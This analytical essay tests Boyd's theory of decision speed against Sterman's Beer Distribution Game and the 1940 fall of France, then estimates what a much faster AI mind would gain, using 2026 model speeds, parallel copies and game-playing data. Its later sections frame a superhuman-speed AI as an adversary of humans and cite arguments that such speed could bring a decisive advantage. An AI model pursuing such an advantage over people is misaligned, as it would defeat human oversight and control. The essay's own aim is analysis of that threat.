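Delay can cause large swings in behaviour even when outside conditions barely change. The best-known demonstration is the Beer Distribution Game, a management exercise from MIT that Sterman (1987) turned into an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each fills orders from the player below and places orders with the player above, and beer takes at least four weeks to arrive after a player orders it. Each week, players pay 50 cents for every case they hold in stock and a dollar for every case they owe a customer. They may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

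The only disturbance in the game is a change in customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week five and stays there until the game ends at around week 36.

Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players and analysed the 11 games, with 44 players, whose records were accurate enough. The players included MIT business students and company executives. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman ran on a computer with the same delays and limited information. The players typically ran out of beer, ordered far too much and then could not get rid of the excess. Unfilled orders peaked at an average of 35 cases between weeks 20 and 25, and stocks peaked at 40 a few weeks later. The swings grew along the chain, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect. Customers' weekly orders had risen by four cases, while the factory's weekly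 orders rose by 28 at their peak.

Sterman traced most of the trouble to players ignoring beer they had ordered but not yet received. A player with empty shelves ordered more beer, saw the shelves still empty the next week and ordered again. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. Most players blamed outside events for the swings their own orders had caused.

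This looks very like the overreaction and underreaction that Boyd expected of a confused enemy, and like the mismatch he described between what people believe and what is happening. It is the best laboratory support for that part of his theory. It also shows that the symptoms can appear with no enemy present, so a headquarters that swings between extremes may be doing so because of its own delays. The players were not paralysed, since they kept placing orders every week, though many of those orders made matters worse.

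The computer rule faced the same beer delivery delays as the players, so most of the players' extra cost came from how they handled the delay. A slow headquarters could therefore avoid much of this damage without becoming faster, by keeping a careful record of orders already on their way and giving them time to work before adding more. This is harder in war, where an enemy may destroy the reserve on the road and the staff cannot assume it will arrive.

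No player in these experiments faced an opponent thousands of times faster, or any opponent trying to confuse them. A forest fire does not deliberately exploit gaps in the line, and customer demand in Sterman's game changed only once. The important factor in both games is the length of the delay compared with how quickly the situation changes. If the fire could cross the map before the first unit moved, no order given after the alarm would make any difference, however skilled the fire chief. The result would depend on where the units already stood and whether they were allowed to start work without orders.

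## The fall of France in 1940

In May 1940 the best French units were in the wrong place, and few of their commanders felt free to move without orders. Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May and defeated them within six weeks, although the two sides were about even on paper. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, counts 135 German divisions against 151 Allied ones. Ng, in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"*, counts about 2,500 German tanks against 3,254 French tanks at the front, and says the best French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than any German model.

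Since numbers explain so little of the French defeat, many writers have turned to speed. *Time for a Rethink?* (Robinson, 2024) quotes the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who thought the new tempo "caused a spreading paralysis" among the French. Boyd made the campaign one of his leading examples. It tests his theory better than Korea does, because it set whole headquarters against each other. French commanders were certainly confused by the end, so the useful evidence is whether they lost control before they lost the battle.

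### From the frontier to the Channel

Germany sent one army group into the Netherlands and northern Belgium, where the French expected the main attack. It sent most of its armour further south, through the hilly Ardennes forest, to cross the Meuse and drive for the coast behind the Allied armies. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied supreme commander, reacted to the invasion by moving his best forces north into Belgium, as he had planned.

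French planners generally expected a German force to need at least a week to get through the forest, bring up its heavy guns and attack across the river. In a 1938 map exercise, General André Prételat estimated that the Germans would need only sixty hours to reach the river and one more day to cross it. His superiors thought this too pessimistic. Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013) records that three days before the attack, General Charles Huntziger, whose Second Army held the Meuse at Sedan, said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there.

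General Heinz Guderian's panzer corps reached Sedan on the evening of 12 May, after about sixty hours. The French had held an accurate forecast of this advance for two years, and producing it had not required quick thinking.

Further north, near Dinant, soldiers of General Erwin Rommel's division crossed the Meuse at Houx before midnight on 12 May. The French corps commander heard about it at seven the next morning, according to Julian Jackson's *The Fall of France* (2003).

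On 13 May German aircraft bombed the French positions at Sedan for hours, and in the afternoon infantry and engineers crossed the Meuse in rubber boats. That evening a rumour spread among French gunners that German tanks had reached Bulson, a village a few kilometres behind the river, although no German tank had yet crossed. Batteries abandoned their guns, and other troops joined them on the road south.

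The gunners at Bulson panicked after a day under air attack, when a rumour of German tanks reached them before any tanks did. The episode resembles Boyd's theory in that frightened men reacted to an enemy who was not there, but the Germans had not made decisions faster than the French. In *Case Yellow*, Porch (2022) reconstructs the collapse from the papers of a secret post-war committee on suspicious withdrawals. He points out that soldiers often panic in war, and that this panic mattered because of where it happened.

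At seven on the evening of 13 May, General Pierre Lafontaine, who commanded the French 55th Division at Sedan, received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counter-attack. Jackson relates that he gave the order to attack nine hours later. During those hours the Germans ferried tanks over the river and sent them forward as they landed. The French attacked at dawn on 14 May and made some progress until the German tanks arrived.

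A much larger French force was gathering to the south under General Jean Flavigny. Frieser counts about 300 tanks in this force and the units around it. Flavigny's armoured division was still reorganising when it received its orders, according to Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site. Flavigny was supposed to attack on 14 May. His tanks arrived that morning but had to refuel and get into position, and in the evening he called off the attack and spread them along the front in small groups. He tried again on the 15th, but only part of his force went forward.

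By then Guderian had turned two of his three armoured divisions west and left the third to guard the bridgehead. He did this in the early afternoon of 14 May, less than a day after his first boats crossed. Frieser doubts he would have taken the risk if he had guessed what was building up behind the hills to the south. A general with better information might have waited and given Flavigny the extra day he needed.

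The French 1st Armoured Division stopped to refuel near Flavion on the evening of 14 May, a few kilometres from Rommel's leading tanks. Neither side knew the other was there. Rommel's men found the French tanks the next morning, many of them still waiting for fuel.

On 15 May Gamelin told the war minister, Édouard Daladier, that the panzers had broken through. Daladier told him to counter-attack at once, but Gamelin answered that he had no reserves. Charles de Gaulle, then a colonel, later led three armoured counter-attacks that became part of his legend, though Porch considers them improvised and totally ineffective. The government replaced Gamelin with General Maxime Weygand on 19 May. Guderian's tanks reached Abbeville on 20 May, and a battalion reached the sea that night, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

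| Place and date | German side | French side |
|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, 10–12 May | About 60 hours from the border to the Meuse | Most planners expected the attack on the river after a week or more |
| Houx, 12–13 May | First troops across before midnight | Corps commander hears more than 7 hours later |
| Sedan, 13–14 May | Tanks cross overnight and move forward as they land | 9 hours between receiving troops and ordering an attack |
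| South and west of Sedan, 14–15 May | Guderian turns west within 24 hours of the first crossing | More than 24 hours between the tanks' arrival and a partial attack |

The German advance was slower than its reputation suggests. The panzers took six days to get from the Sedan bridgehead to Abbeville, about 225 kilometres away in a straight line. That averages less than two kilometres an hour, day and night. French messages could travel much faster by telephone or motorcycle, so most of the French delay arose before a message was sent or after it arrived, while someone waited for information or prepared to act on it.

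### Why French orders took so long

The French army had chosen to be slow, for reasons that made sense in the 1920s. It relied on conscripts with little training, the First World War had left the country short of young men, and its generals expected another long war in which they would have to conserve lives. They therefore adopted a doctrine called methodical battle. Units followed a strict timetable as they moved between lines marked on the map, under cover of massed artillery, and senior officers kept control of both the units and the guns.

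*A Policy of Defeat*, by Campbell and McIntyre, reports that the French army spent 0.15% of its budget on communications between 1923 and 1939. The army planned to fight by timetable, which required few radios, so commanders used field telephones and couriers, as they had in 1918. Corps and higher headquarters controlled the heavy guns, and artillery observers did not have to accompany the units they supported, so a battalion commander who saw German tanks bunched on a road could not simply call for fire.

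The army's 1936 manual recognised that engines and new weapons would speed up battle, but the commission that wrote it decided that commanders could keep exercising control as before.

French doctrine may help explain Lafontaine's nine hours. It told him to seal off a breach first, which the French called *colmatage* (plugging), and then to strike back with infantry and artillery in a prepared attack. Jackson thinks this training made him reluctant to hurry. He also had bad communications, and retreating soldiers blocked the roads, slowing his tanks to a crawl. Faster thinking could have shortened the planning but would not have cleared the roads, and a general who skipped the preparation might have sent his infantry to attack at night without artillery or tanks.

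The same habits slowed the highest level of command. Gamelin worked from the Château de Vincennes, on the edge of Paris, without a radio, and depended on the telephone and messengers. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, had his headquarters some distance away.

Jackson describes how this affected General René Prioux, whose cavalry corps had fallen back from Belgium and who was eager to attack the German corridor from the north. On 17 May Prioux telephoned Georges for orders. Georges said that he might be useful to the Ninth Army but that this was not an order, and told him to do nothing without consulting the army group, which might want him for something else. Prioux still had a force, though his units were scattered, but he spent part of the day finding out who had the authority to give him orders.

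Other commanders did lose their nerve. *Dark Days of Spring*, an account on the veterans' site RallyPoint, describes Georges on the night after the crossing, sitting in an armchair with his head in his hands. He said that two divisions had fled under bombing and that German tanks were in Bulson. A colleague, General Aimé Doumenc, showed him on the map that three armoured divisions were still intact and could eliminate the bridgehead, but Georges was not convinced.

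Georges's distress is the best evidence that shock reached the French high command early, while the French could still have responded. But he was reacting to a real defeat, since two divisions had broken and the Germans had crossed the river. His distress does not show that the speed of German decisions had already disoriented him. The news he received was also partly false, because the report of tanks in Bulson came from the rumour.

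Robinson argues from Gamelin's conversation with Daladier that the high command was not paralysed at all, since Gamelin understood the situation on 15 May and could say exactly what he lacked. This is a good answer to Liddell Hart, who wrote about mentally unfit soldiers, but a weaker one to the claim that a command can be paralysed even when its general is thinking clearly. Gamelin had dozens of divisions in Belgium and could not get them to Sedan.

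### The German high command falls behind its own tanks

According to Günter Roth, who wrote the preface to Frieser's book, the German generals did not plan a blitzkrieg. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* quotes him as saying that Guderian broke out of Sedan on his own initiative and against the instructions of Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff. The breakout gave the attack momentum nobody had calculated in advance.

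Guderian's superiors then tried to slow him down. General Ewald von Kleist, who commanded the group of panzer corps, ordered a halt on the night of 15 May but gave way when Guderian protested. On the 17th Kleist stopped him again, and Guderian offered to resign. He was soon allowed to advance again to carry out a "reconnaissance in force", which he interpreted broadly. Much of this story comes from Guderian's memoirs, and he had reason to cast himself as its hero. But Rothbrust (1988), in *The Cut of the Scythe*, follows Guderian's corps day by day from 10 to 15 May and also finds "an endless friction" between its staff and the headquarters above it.

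A week later General Gerd von Rundstedt halted the tanks again, this time near Dunkirk, and Hitler confirmed the order. According to HistoryNet, the speed of the advance had surprised even Hitler, who worried about tank losses and Allied counter-attacks and expected a long campaign for Paris. The pause helped more than 300,000 British and French soldiers escape by sea.

The German side had a short decision cycle at Guderian's level and a long one further up. Hitler and Rundstedt were anxious about a southern flank that the French were in no condition to attack. By Boyd's reasoning, they should have been nearly as disoriented as the French. Their confusion did less damage because their subordinates did not wait for them. German officers trained to act on the aim of an order, and Campbell and McIntyre note that the army had put radios into its units down to the lowest level. When headquarters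 fell behind, French divisions usually stopped, but German tanks tended to keep going.

### Explanations that start before the fighting

Shuster considers the French plan the decisive failure. Gamelin first planned to send ten French and five British divisions to a line along the river Dyle in Belgium. In March 1940 he raised the total to 30 and extended the advance to Breda in the Netherlands. The Seventh Army was to go to Breda. Until the previous autumn, he had meant to keep it largely in reserve near Reims, within reach of Sedan.

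By moving north, Gamelin hoped to add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to his own and keep the British in the war. Georges warned that the main attack might come in the centre and that the plan took away the reserves, but Gamelin overruled him. When the Germans crossed the Meuse, the Seventh Army was about 240 kilometres away. Shuster agrees that German tempo then prevented the Allies from coordinating a response, but he thinks the plan had already caused most of the damage.

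Ernest May's *Strange Victory*, which Shuster cites, emphasizes the failure of French intelligence. French officers had collected many clues that pointed to the Ardennes, but nobody combined them into an estimate of what the Germans intended. In Boyd's terms this was a failure of orientation, and because the French had months to make that estimate, the speed of their decision cycle hardly mattered.

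Another explanation is the poor quality of the troops at Sedan. The 55th and 71st Divisions consisted mostly of older reservists with poor equipment and leadership. Ng thinks the decision to trust the Ardennes to third-rate troops was probably the one most responsible for France's defeat. Air power also mattered. German bombing broke the defenders' nerve on 13 May, and British bombers lost 44 aircraft in 72 sorties when they attacked the crossings the next day, according to Byford's *The Battle of France, May 1940*.

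Luck also played a part in the German victory. The first German plan put the main effort in Belgium, where Gamelin expected it, but Hitler rejected the plan as too predictable. The historian Geoffrey Wawro, interviewed by Laurence Rees in *Success of the German Army*, calls the victory "almost accidental". Frieser also denies that it was inevitable. He considers both armies and both plans sound and attributes the outcome to how each side carried out its plan in the confusion of battle.

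Robert Doughty, the historian Campbell and McIntyre draw on for their account of French doctrine, traces much of the French weakness to methodical battle. His explanation is the closest to Boyd's, since an army that needs a day to prepare an attack will be late against one that needs a few hours. But Doughty attributes the slowness to the army's own training, which would have made it slow against any opponent.

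### Gembloux and the fighting in June

These explanations fit the breakthrough at Sedan about equally well, but they imply different outcomes for the rest of the campaign, where the same armies met under other conditions.

The battle at Gembloux in central Belgium on 14 and 15 May is evidence against the claim that fast armour shocks a slower army into paralysis. General Erich Hoepner attacked the French First Army there with two panzer divisions, without waiting for his infantry. The French had good troops in strongpoints, and their artillery broke up the assault. Robinson treats Gembloux, unlike Sedan, as a fair test of French doctrine. I think the test slightly favoured the French, because Hoepner attacked too early and Gembloux was not the main German effort. Still, the defenders used methodical battle against panzers on the same days that Flavigny was failing to organise his attack.

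The two battles differed largely in what the French had to decide. At Gembloux, the Germans had to cross ground within range of the French guns, and the gunners could follow their existing plan. Once the French line had broken at Sedan, every useful move required a new order.

The June fighting is harder for the shock theory to explain, because the French fought harder than they had in May. Germany began the second half of the campaign on 5 June with 142 divisions, against 60 French and four British. The French had lost most of their modern equipment and had just seen what the panzers could do, so if tempo wears down a command's ability to think, they should have collapsed faster than before. Weygand placed his troops in villages prepared for defence on all sides, so that a garrison could go on fighting after tanks had passed it. Robinson reports that Hoepner's corps lost 80 of the 500 armoured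 vehicles in its first wave on the first day. The British historian Martin Alexander studied the French army's performance in these weeks in *After Dunkirk* (2007), and Robinson quotes his comparison of the army to a boxer who is dazed by an early punch, clears his head and fights on.

The remaining weakness was in the middle of the chain of command. Corps commanders were often overwhelmed and failed to coordinate their divisions, which fought separate battles. The Germans committed most of their reserves and broke through, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

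Weak French divisions explain the defeat at Sedan and the better showing elsewhere, but their weakness does little to explain why nobody repaired the damage between 14 and 20 May. German air power does not easily explain why French soldiers stood their ground in June, when the Luftwaffe was still there, though troops in scattered villages make poorer targets. The lack of a reserve explains both the speed of the collapse in May and the defeat in June, when the best of the army was gone.

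Flavigny had a powerful force a short drive from a bridgehead that one German division was guarding, but he could not get it to attack on the day when an attack would have mattered, so a lack of reserves does not explain his failure. More reserves would have helped only if someone had used them faster than he did, or if there had been enough of them to make a late attack worthwhile.

The late orders and the shortage of reserves are therefore connected. When Gamelin sent the Seventh Army to Breda, he left himself less time to respond than his army's methods required. Had that army still been at Reims, the French could have had a third chance after Lafontaine and Flavigny both failed, even at their usual pace. On this reading, tempo contributed to the defeat by making French orders too late to matter. The evidence that it also impaired French thinking is much weaker, and a good part of it comes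 from men who had been bombed all day or had just learned that their front had collapsed.

### Robinson, Brown and the sources Boyd trusted

Boyd learned about this campaign from books, and Robinson believes they misled him. Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) argues that manoeuvre warfare rests on "a foundation of deceit". After the war, German generals such as Guderian, Halder and Erich von Manstein wrote memoirs that flattered themselves and blamed others. Liddell Hart helped spread their version and tried to take credit for inspiring the blitzkrieg. According to Robinson, Boyd built his theory on the generals' accounts and Liddell Hart's.

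Robinson's more serious accusation is that Boyd ignored the testimony of two former German generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, and went on misrepresenting the evidence. Boyd and his circle questioned the two men at conferences in the United States in 1979 and 1980. The generals' answers contradicted many of the ideas that the Americans had hoped to confirm.

Ian Brown, a Marine officer who had written his own book on Boyd, answered Robinson's book in a review, *Opportunity Lost* (Brown, 2021). He accepts the criticism of the memoirs, calls the purely historical chapters the strongest part of the book, and grants that the conferences raise valid questions about the theory. But he objects that Robinson judged Boyd's spoken briefings by a version from 1978, before the conferences took place. Boyd revised his work constantly. The Marine Corps archive holds 33 sets of slides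 for "Patterns of Conflict", several from after 1980, and 44 versions of his other briefings, all from after that year. Robinson did use the 1986 slides, but as Brown points out, they leave out most of what Boyd said aloud.

Brown cites recordings of Boyd discussing Liddell Hart. In about 1986, Boyd told congressional staff that Liddell Hart's book on strategy was "a lot of garbage". In a 1989 lecture, he mentioned Liddell Hart six times, the ancient Chinese writer Sun Tzu 37 times and the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz 46 times. It is therefore hard to see Boyd as Liddell Hart's trusting pupil, at least by the 1980s.

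Brown does less to answer the charge about the generals. He shows that Robinson did not check the later briefings for corrections, which is a fair complaint because Robinson alleges deliberate deception. But Brown does not produce a later briefing in which Boyd corrected the German material, and one of his own quotations suggests that Boyd still took the generals' accounts seriously after he had stopped relying on Liddell Hart. In 1989, Boyd praised an interview with Rundstedt as one of the few good things in another of Liddell Hart's books.

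The accusation of dishonesty looks unproven, but the objection to the sources stands, and it matters more for the theory. A general who won a campaign but later lost the war has reasons to remember his victory as the result of quicker thinking. The best evidence on 1940 now comes from French and German records, and historians who have used them find more improvisation and more dependence on French mistakes than the generals Boyd cited liked to recall.

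### How large the difference was

German divisions and corps often reacted to a new situation within two to four hours, while their French counterparts usually took between half a day and a full day. That makes the Germans three to twelve times faster at these levels, though any ratio is an estimate because nobody timed complete decision cycles in 1940. The gap between the two high commands was smaller or absent.

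A gap of that size, together with a badly placed reserve, was enough to decide the campaign. This supports the claim that a shorter cycle can make an opponent's responses obsolete, and shows that the difference need not be enormous. The size of the gap also makes 1940 a poor guide to an opponent who thinks thousands of times faster. Guderian acted sooner than Lafontaine because he had radios, stood close to the fighting and did not ask permission, and because his men had practised acting on brief orders, not because he thought faster in that sense. Even if he had been able to do a month's thinking in an hour on the evening of 13 May, he would still have had to wait for the engineers to finish the bridge before his tanks could cross.

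## How much extra thinking time a faster mind gets, and what it is worth

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes his two other forms. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds working together, and it does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. A speed superintelligence would give a general more thinking time before each deadline. A collective one would be like having more staff, and a quality one might have ideas that his staff would never have reached.

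At a speedup factor of 10,000, one hour of clock time gives 10,000 hours of thought, which is about 417 days without sleep or five years of 40-hour weeks. Bostrom's examples, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, include reading a book in a few seconds and writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a factor of a million, a mind would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A teacup dropped from table height lands after about 0.4 seconds, which would seem like a little over an hour to a mind running 10,000 times faster than normal, though Bostrom's example of a friend dropping a teacup says the fall would last several hours.

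### The case for a decisive advantage

Suppose a report of an attack reaches a headquarters at nine and orders have to go out by ten. A human staff might compare two or three plans in that hour. An equally able staff that thought 10,000 times faster could write plans for hundreds of possible enemy replies and look for the flaws in each. It could also redraft every order until nobody was likely to misread it, then question its original assumptions. It would have time to think about most surprises, and it would make far fewer mistakes through haste.

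The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, explains how he conveys the difference in speed to people who doubt that AI is dangerous. They usually ask for one story of how things go wrong, think of a way to prevent it, and stop worrying. So he shows them a slow-motion film in which people at a railway station hardly seem to move. Then he asks them to imagine AI systems making decisions and acting ten million times faster than humans for a year, with people standing around like plants. He had tried the argument on about 30 people and shown half of them the film. Those who saw it seemed to spend longer thinking up dangers of their own.

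That is evidence about persuasion and does not show that a factor of ten million is realistic, but the argument may hold at a much lower one. A reader of Critch's post worked out from the frame rates that the film was probably slowed by a factor of only about 26, and the people in it already look like statues. Another reader thought most of the argument would survive at a factor of 100. A third asked readers to imagine a war or a business rivalry in which one side gets only four days a year. Good secrecy would hardly make up for that disadvantage of about 90 to one.

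In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions could be enough for a decisive advantage. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who turned a limited lead in technology and planning into dominance. The conquistadors' lead was not in thinking speed, so the example supports the general claim better than it supports the value of speed.

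### Why clock rates mislead

Critch's factor of ten million comes from comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons. A chip completes about a billion clock cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison but allow a thousand sequential transistor operations for each firing of a neuron, which leaves a factor of 10,000. They use this figure to illustrate what existing hardware could do in principle, and do not predict that anyone will build AI this way.

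*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objects that nothing useful happens in a single clock cycle. A language model works mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers. On Nvidia's A100, a chip that runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second, even the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model needs around 200 of these larger multiplications in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

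Each token therefore takes about 28 million clock cycles, which more than cancels the ten-million-fold lead. A fast neuron could fire twice in the same 20 milliseconds. The post concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Newer hardware exceeds the post's figure of 50 tokens a second, but the objection to counting clock cycles still holds.

An engineer who works on AI chips replied that the comparison was unfair to machines, because the brain has dedicated wiring for every connection and a chip could have that too. He estimated that such hardware could run about a million times faster than the brain, though a model with 175 billion connections would need roughly 310,000 times the silicon of Nvidia's H100 chip. One objection was that light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so a kilometre-wide chip could not synchronize all its parts at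 a billion cycles a second. The engineer would split the design into thousands of smaller chips with optical links, which solves the timing problem, but each token would still have to wait for signals to travel between chips. He also doubted that anyone would build it, since slower shared hardware earns more from the same silicon.

Anders Sandberg reviewed the physical limits in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2019) and found that computers are still far from the limits on processing speed, but communication and sensing have already reached theirs. The speedup factor could therefore keep growing while messages arrive no sooner. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. To a mind with a speedup factor of 10,000, sending a question that far and getting an answer would seem to take more than half an hour.

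### How fast the models of 2026 are

The most direct measure of a model's speed is how many tokens it produces per second in a single answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that reaches 750, up to 14 times the standard speed. This version is the same model running on chips from the chipmaker Cerebras. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, produced 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 23 times faster than the model's median provider.

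The highest figures come from Taalas, a company that builds a single model permanently into a chip. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Taalas reports 17,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model. *Taalas HC1* mentions a simulation in which the same approach reached about 12,000 tokens a second with a model more than eighty times larger.

Comparing these speeds with typing gives a rough speedup factor. A reply in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* equates 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second, and puts a quick typist at one word a second.

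| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of a quick typist's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Large model on an A100, estimate | 50 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | 750 | 300 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 390 |
| 671-billion-parameter model on Taalas chips, simulated | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 6,800 |

By this measure, a factor in the thousands no longer seems far-fetched, but the comparison overstates the machines' advantage. Someone writing a report does much more thinking than typing, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words to itself before it answers. At multiplying numbers, though, machines have been billions of times faster than people for decades.

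The fastest systems are also not the most capable. In one edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 had the highest output speed, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest for intelligence. The kind of opponent assumed in the argument would need both speed and intelligence in one system. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode comes closer to combining them than a small model built into a chip does.

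Timing whole tasks better shows what the extra speed is worth. Cerebras (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol legal, financial and engineering assignments at both speeds, and the fast version finished them 5.6 times faster. If the model was writing 14 times faster throughout, about 12% of the original time must have gone to other steps, such as running programs or fetching files. In that case, even infinitely fast writing would make these assignments only about nine times faster. That limit would be somewhat higher if the model averaged less than its top speed.

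A second test by the company had a similar result, though it compared two different models. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that the fast version answered the 2,500 doctoral-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. The faster model wrote about 11 times as fast and finished in about one-seventh of the time.

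### One fast mind or many copies

The most striking speedup on a large task in 2026 came mainly from using many copies of a model at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. The project took 11 days, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which makes the speedup in calendar time about 33-fold.

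At its busiest, the project had about 64 copies of Claude working at once in teams of four, in which one copy wrote or repaired code, two looked for mistakes and one made the corrections. Together, the copies produced 690 million tokens over 11 days. That averages about 730 tokens a second, or 11 per copy if all 64 had been running the whole time. Er's comparison implies that Fable 5, the model Sumner used in a pre-release version, writes nearly 70 tokens a second. A typical copy therefore seems to have spent most of its time reading, waiting for the computer or idle.

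Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours, while 64 copies running day and night for 11 days would put in almost 17,000. If most of the copies were running most of the time, one copy achieved less in an hour than one engineer would have. Both totals are rough, because the number of copies varied and the human figure is a guess by someone who now works for Anthropic. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the speedup came from running many copies around the clock.

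Bun suited this treatment because its code was split into 1,448 files that different copies could translate separately. Its test suite also had about a million checks that worked whichever language Bun was written in, so the copies could quickly tell whether a change was right. Writing the first version took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the remaining time went on getting the code to run and pass its tests.

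Many tasks do not divide so well. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind can do a team's jobs one after another, but a team cannot always match a fast mind's speed on a single job. The guide considers one possible advantage of a team, that its members may know different things, but answers that a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times.

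It is easier to buy more copies of an AI than to make a single copy think faster. Cerebras explains that when engineers split a model across more chips, the chips have to exchange results after every layer. Each chip then does less of the calculation but spends more time coordinating, and beyond a certain point adding chips slows the answer down. Cerebras has an interest in saying this because it sells a different design, but *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) similarly argues that many software calculations have steps that cannot run in parallel, so more hardware may not speed them up much.

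In a conflict, a thousand copies could watch a thousand places at once and draft replies to a thousand messages without tiring. This would overload an enemy headquarters in roughly the way Boyd wanted. But if each copy needs ten minutes to think through a surprise, the first well-considered answer still takes about ten minutes. Premise 1 of the argument requires an adversary that thinks much faster than humans, and many copies satisfy it only for work that can be split among them.

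### What another doubling of thinking time buys

Board games give the cleanest measurements, because the rules are fixed and a program can play itself with different amounts of time. Players measure strength in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64% and a 200-point lead about 76%. In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller had the chess program Komodo play matches against itself with twice as much time on one side. At very short time limits, the extra time was worth about 140 points. After he had doubled both sides' limits seven more times, having twice as much time as the opponent was worth only about 50.

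In Go, thinking time was worth more. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) rated DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero at about 3,050 points when it played without searching ahead and about 5,200 when it had five seconds to search. The program could explore perhaps 20,000 continuations in that time, which is about 14 doublings from one, so each doubling was worth roughly 150 points on average.

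A 10,000-fold speedup is about 13 doublings of thinking time. Even at 50 Elo points per doubling, that would add up to some 660 points and an expected score of nearly 98% against an equally skilled opponent. The real gain in chess would be smaller, because each doubling adds less than the one before and strong players draw more often, but the advantage would still be overwhelming. Speed can decide a contest despite diminishing returns, because many small gains add up even if each is worth less than the last.

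The same games show how much the quality of thinking matters. Silver and colleagues (2018) tested a later program, AlphaZero, against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero was better at choosing which positions to examine. It won the match, and it still won when Stockfish had ten times as long to think.

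Language models also gain from longer reasoning, though more of it doesn't always help. Customers can choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 got its best overall score, 50, on the second-highest of five effort settings. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, came first in the November 2026 leaderboard on its highest setting, just ahead of its second-highest. GPT-6.2 Astra at full effort came third, and Fable 5.2 on its third-highest setting came fourth. At the top of the leaderboard, a step in effort therefore makes about as much difference as a change of model.

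Lower in the same table, extra time does not make up for a weak model. The top entry scores 65 and takes about 42 minutes per task, while Solar Pro 4 scores 14 and takes more than an hour. A better model may also need less time. In OpenAI's simulations of tasks on a computer desktop, *GPT-6 Astra* succeeded 72.6% of the time and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 65.7% of the time and took about 75.

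Returns diminish even faster in planning for every contingency than in chess. Suppose a plan depends on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bridge still stands or an ally will help. The answers can combine in about a million ways. A mind that gets 10,000 hours of thought in one clock hour can spend 34 seconds on each combination. At 34 seconds each, a planner at human speed could cover about a hundred combinations in that hour, which is enough for six or seven questions. The ten-thousandfold speedup therefore lets the planner cover 13 more questions, and doubling the speed again would add just one.

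A sensible planner doesn't work through every combination of possibilities, because many call for the same response. A fast mind could spend its first subjective month working out which questions matter, and it might find a move that works whether or not a particular bridge is standing. This is a convincing argument for speed, but the gain comes from choosing well what to think about, and an able human staff does some of that too.

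The history of research is less encouraging, at least about adding minds. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one reader said he had counted important advances using four different lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, which leaves most new work unread. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene said each of his experiments had been far more complicated than the one before. If he is right, a faster mind would reach the hard problems sooner but would face the same difficulty.

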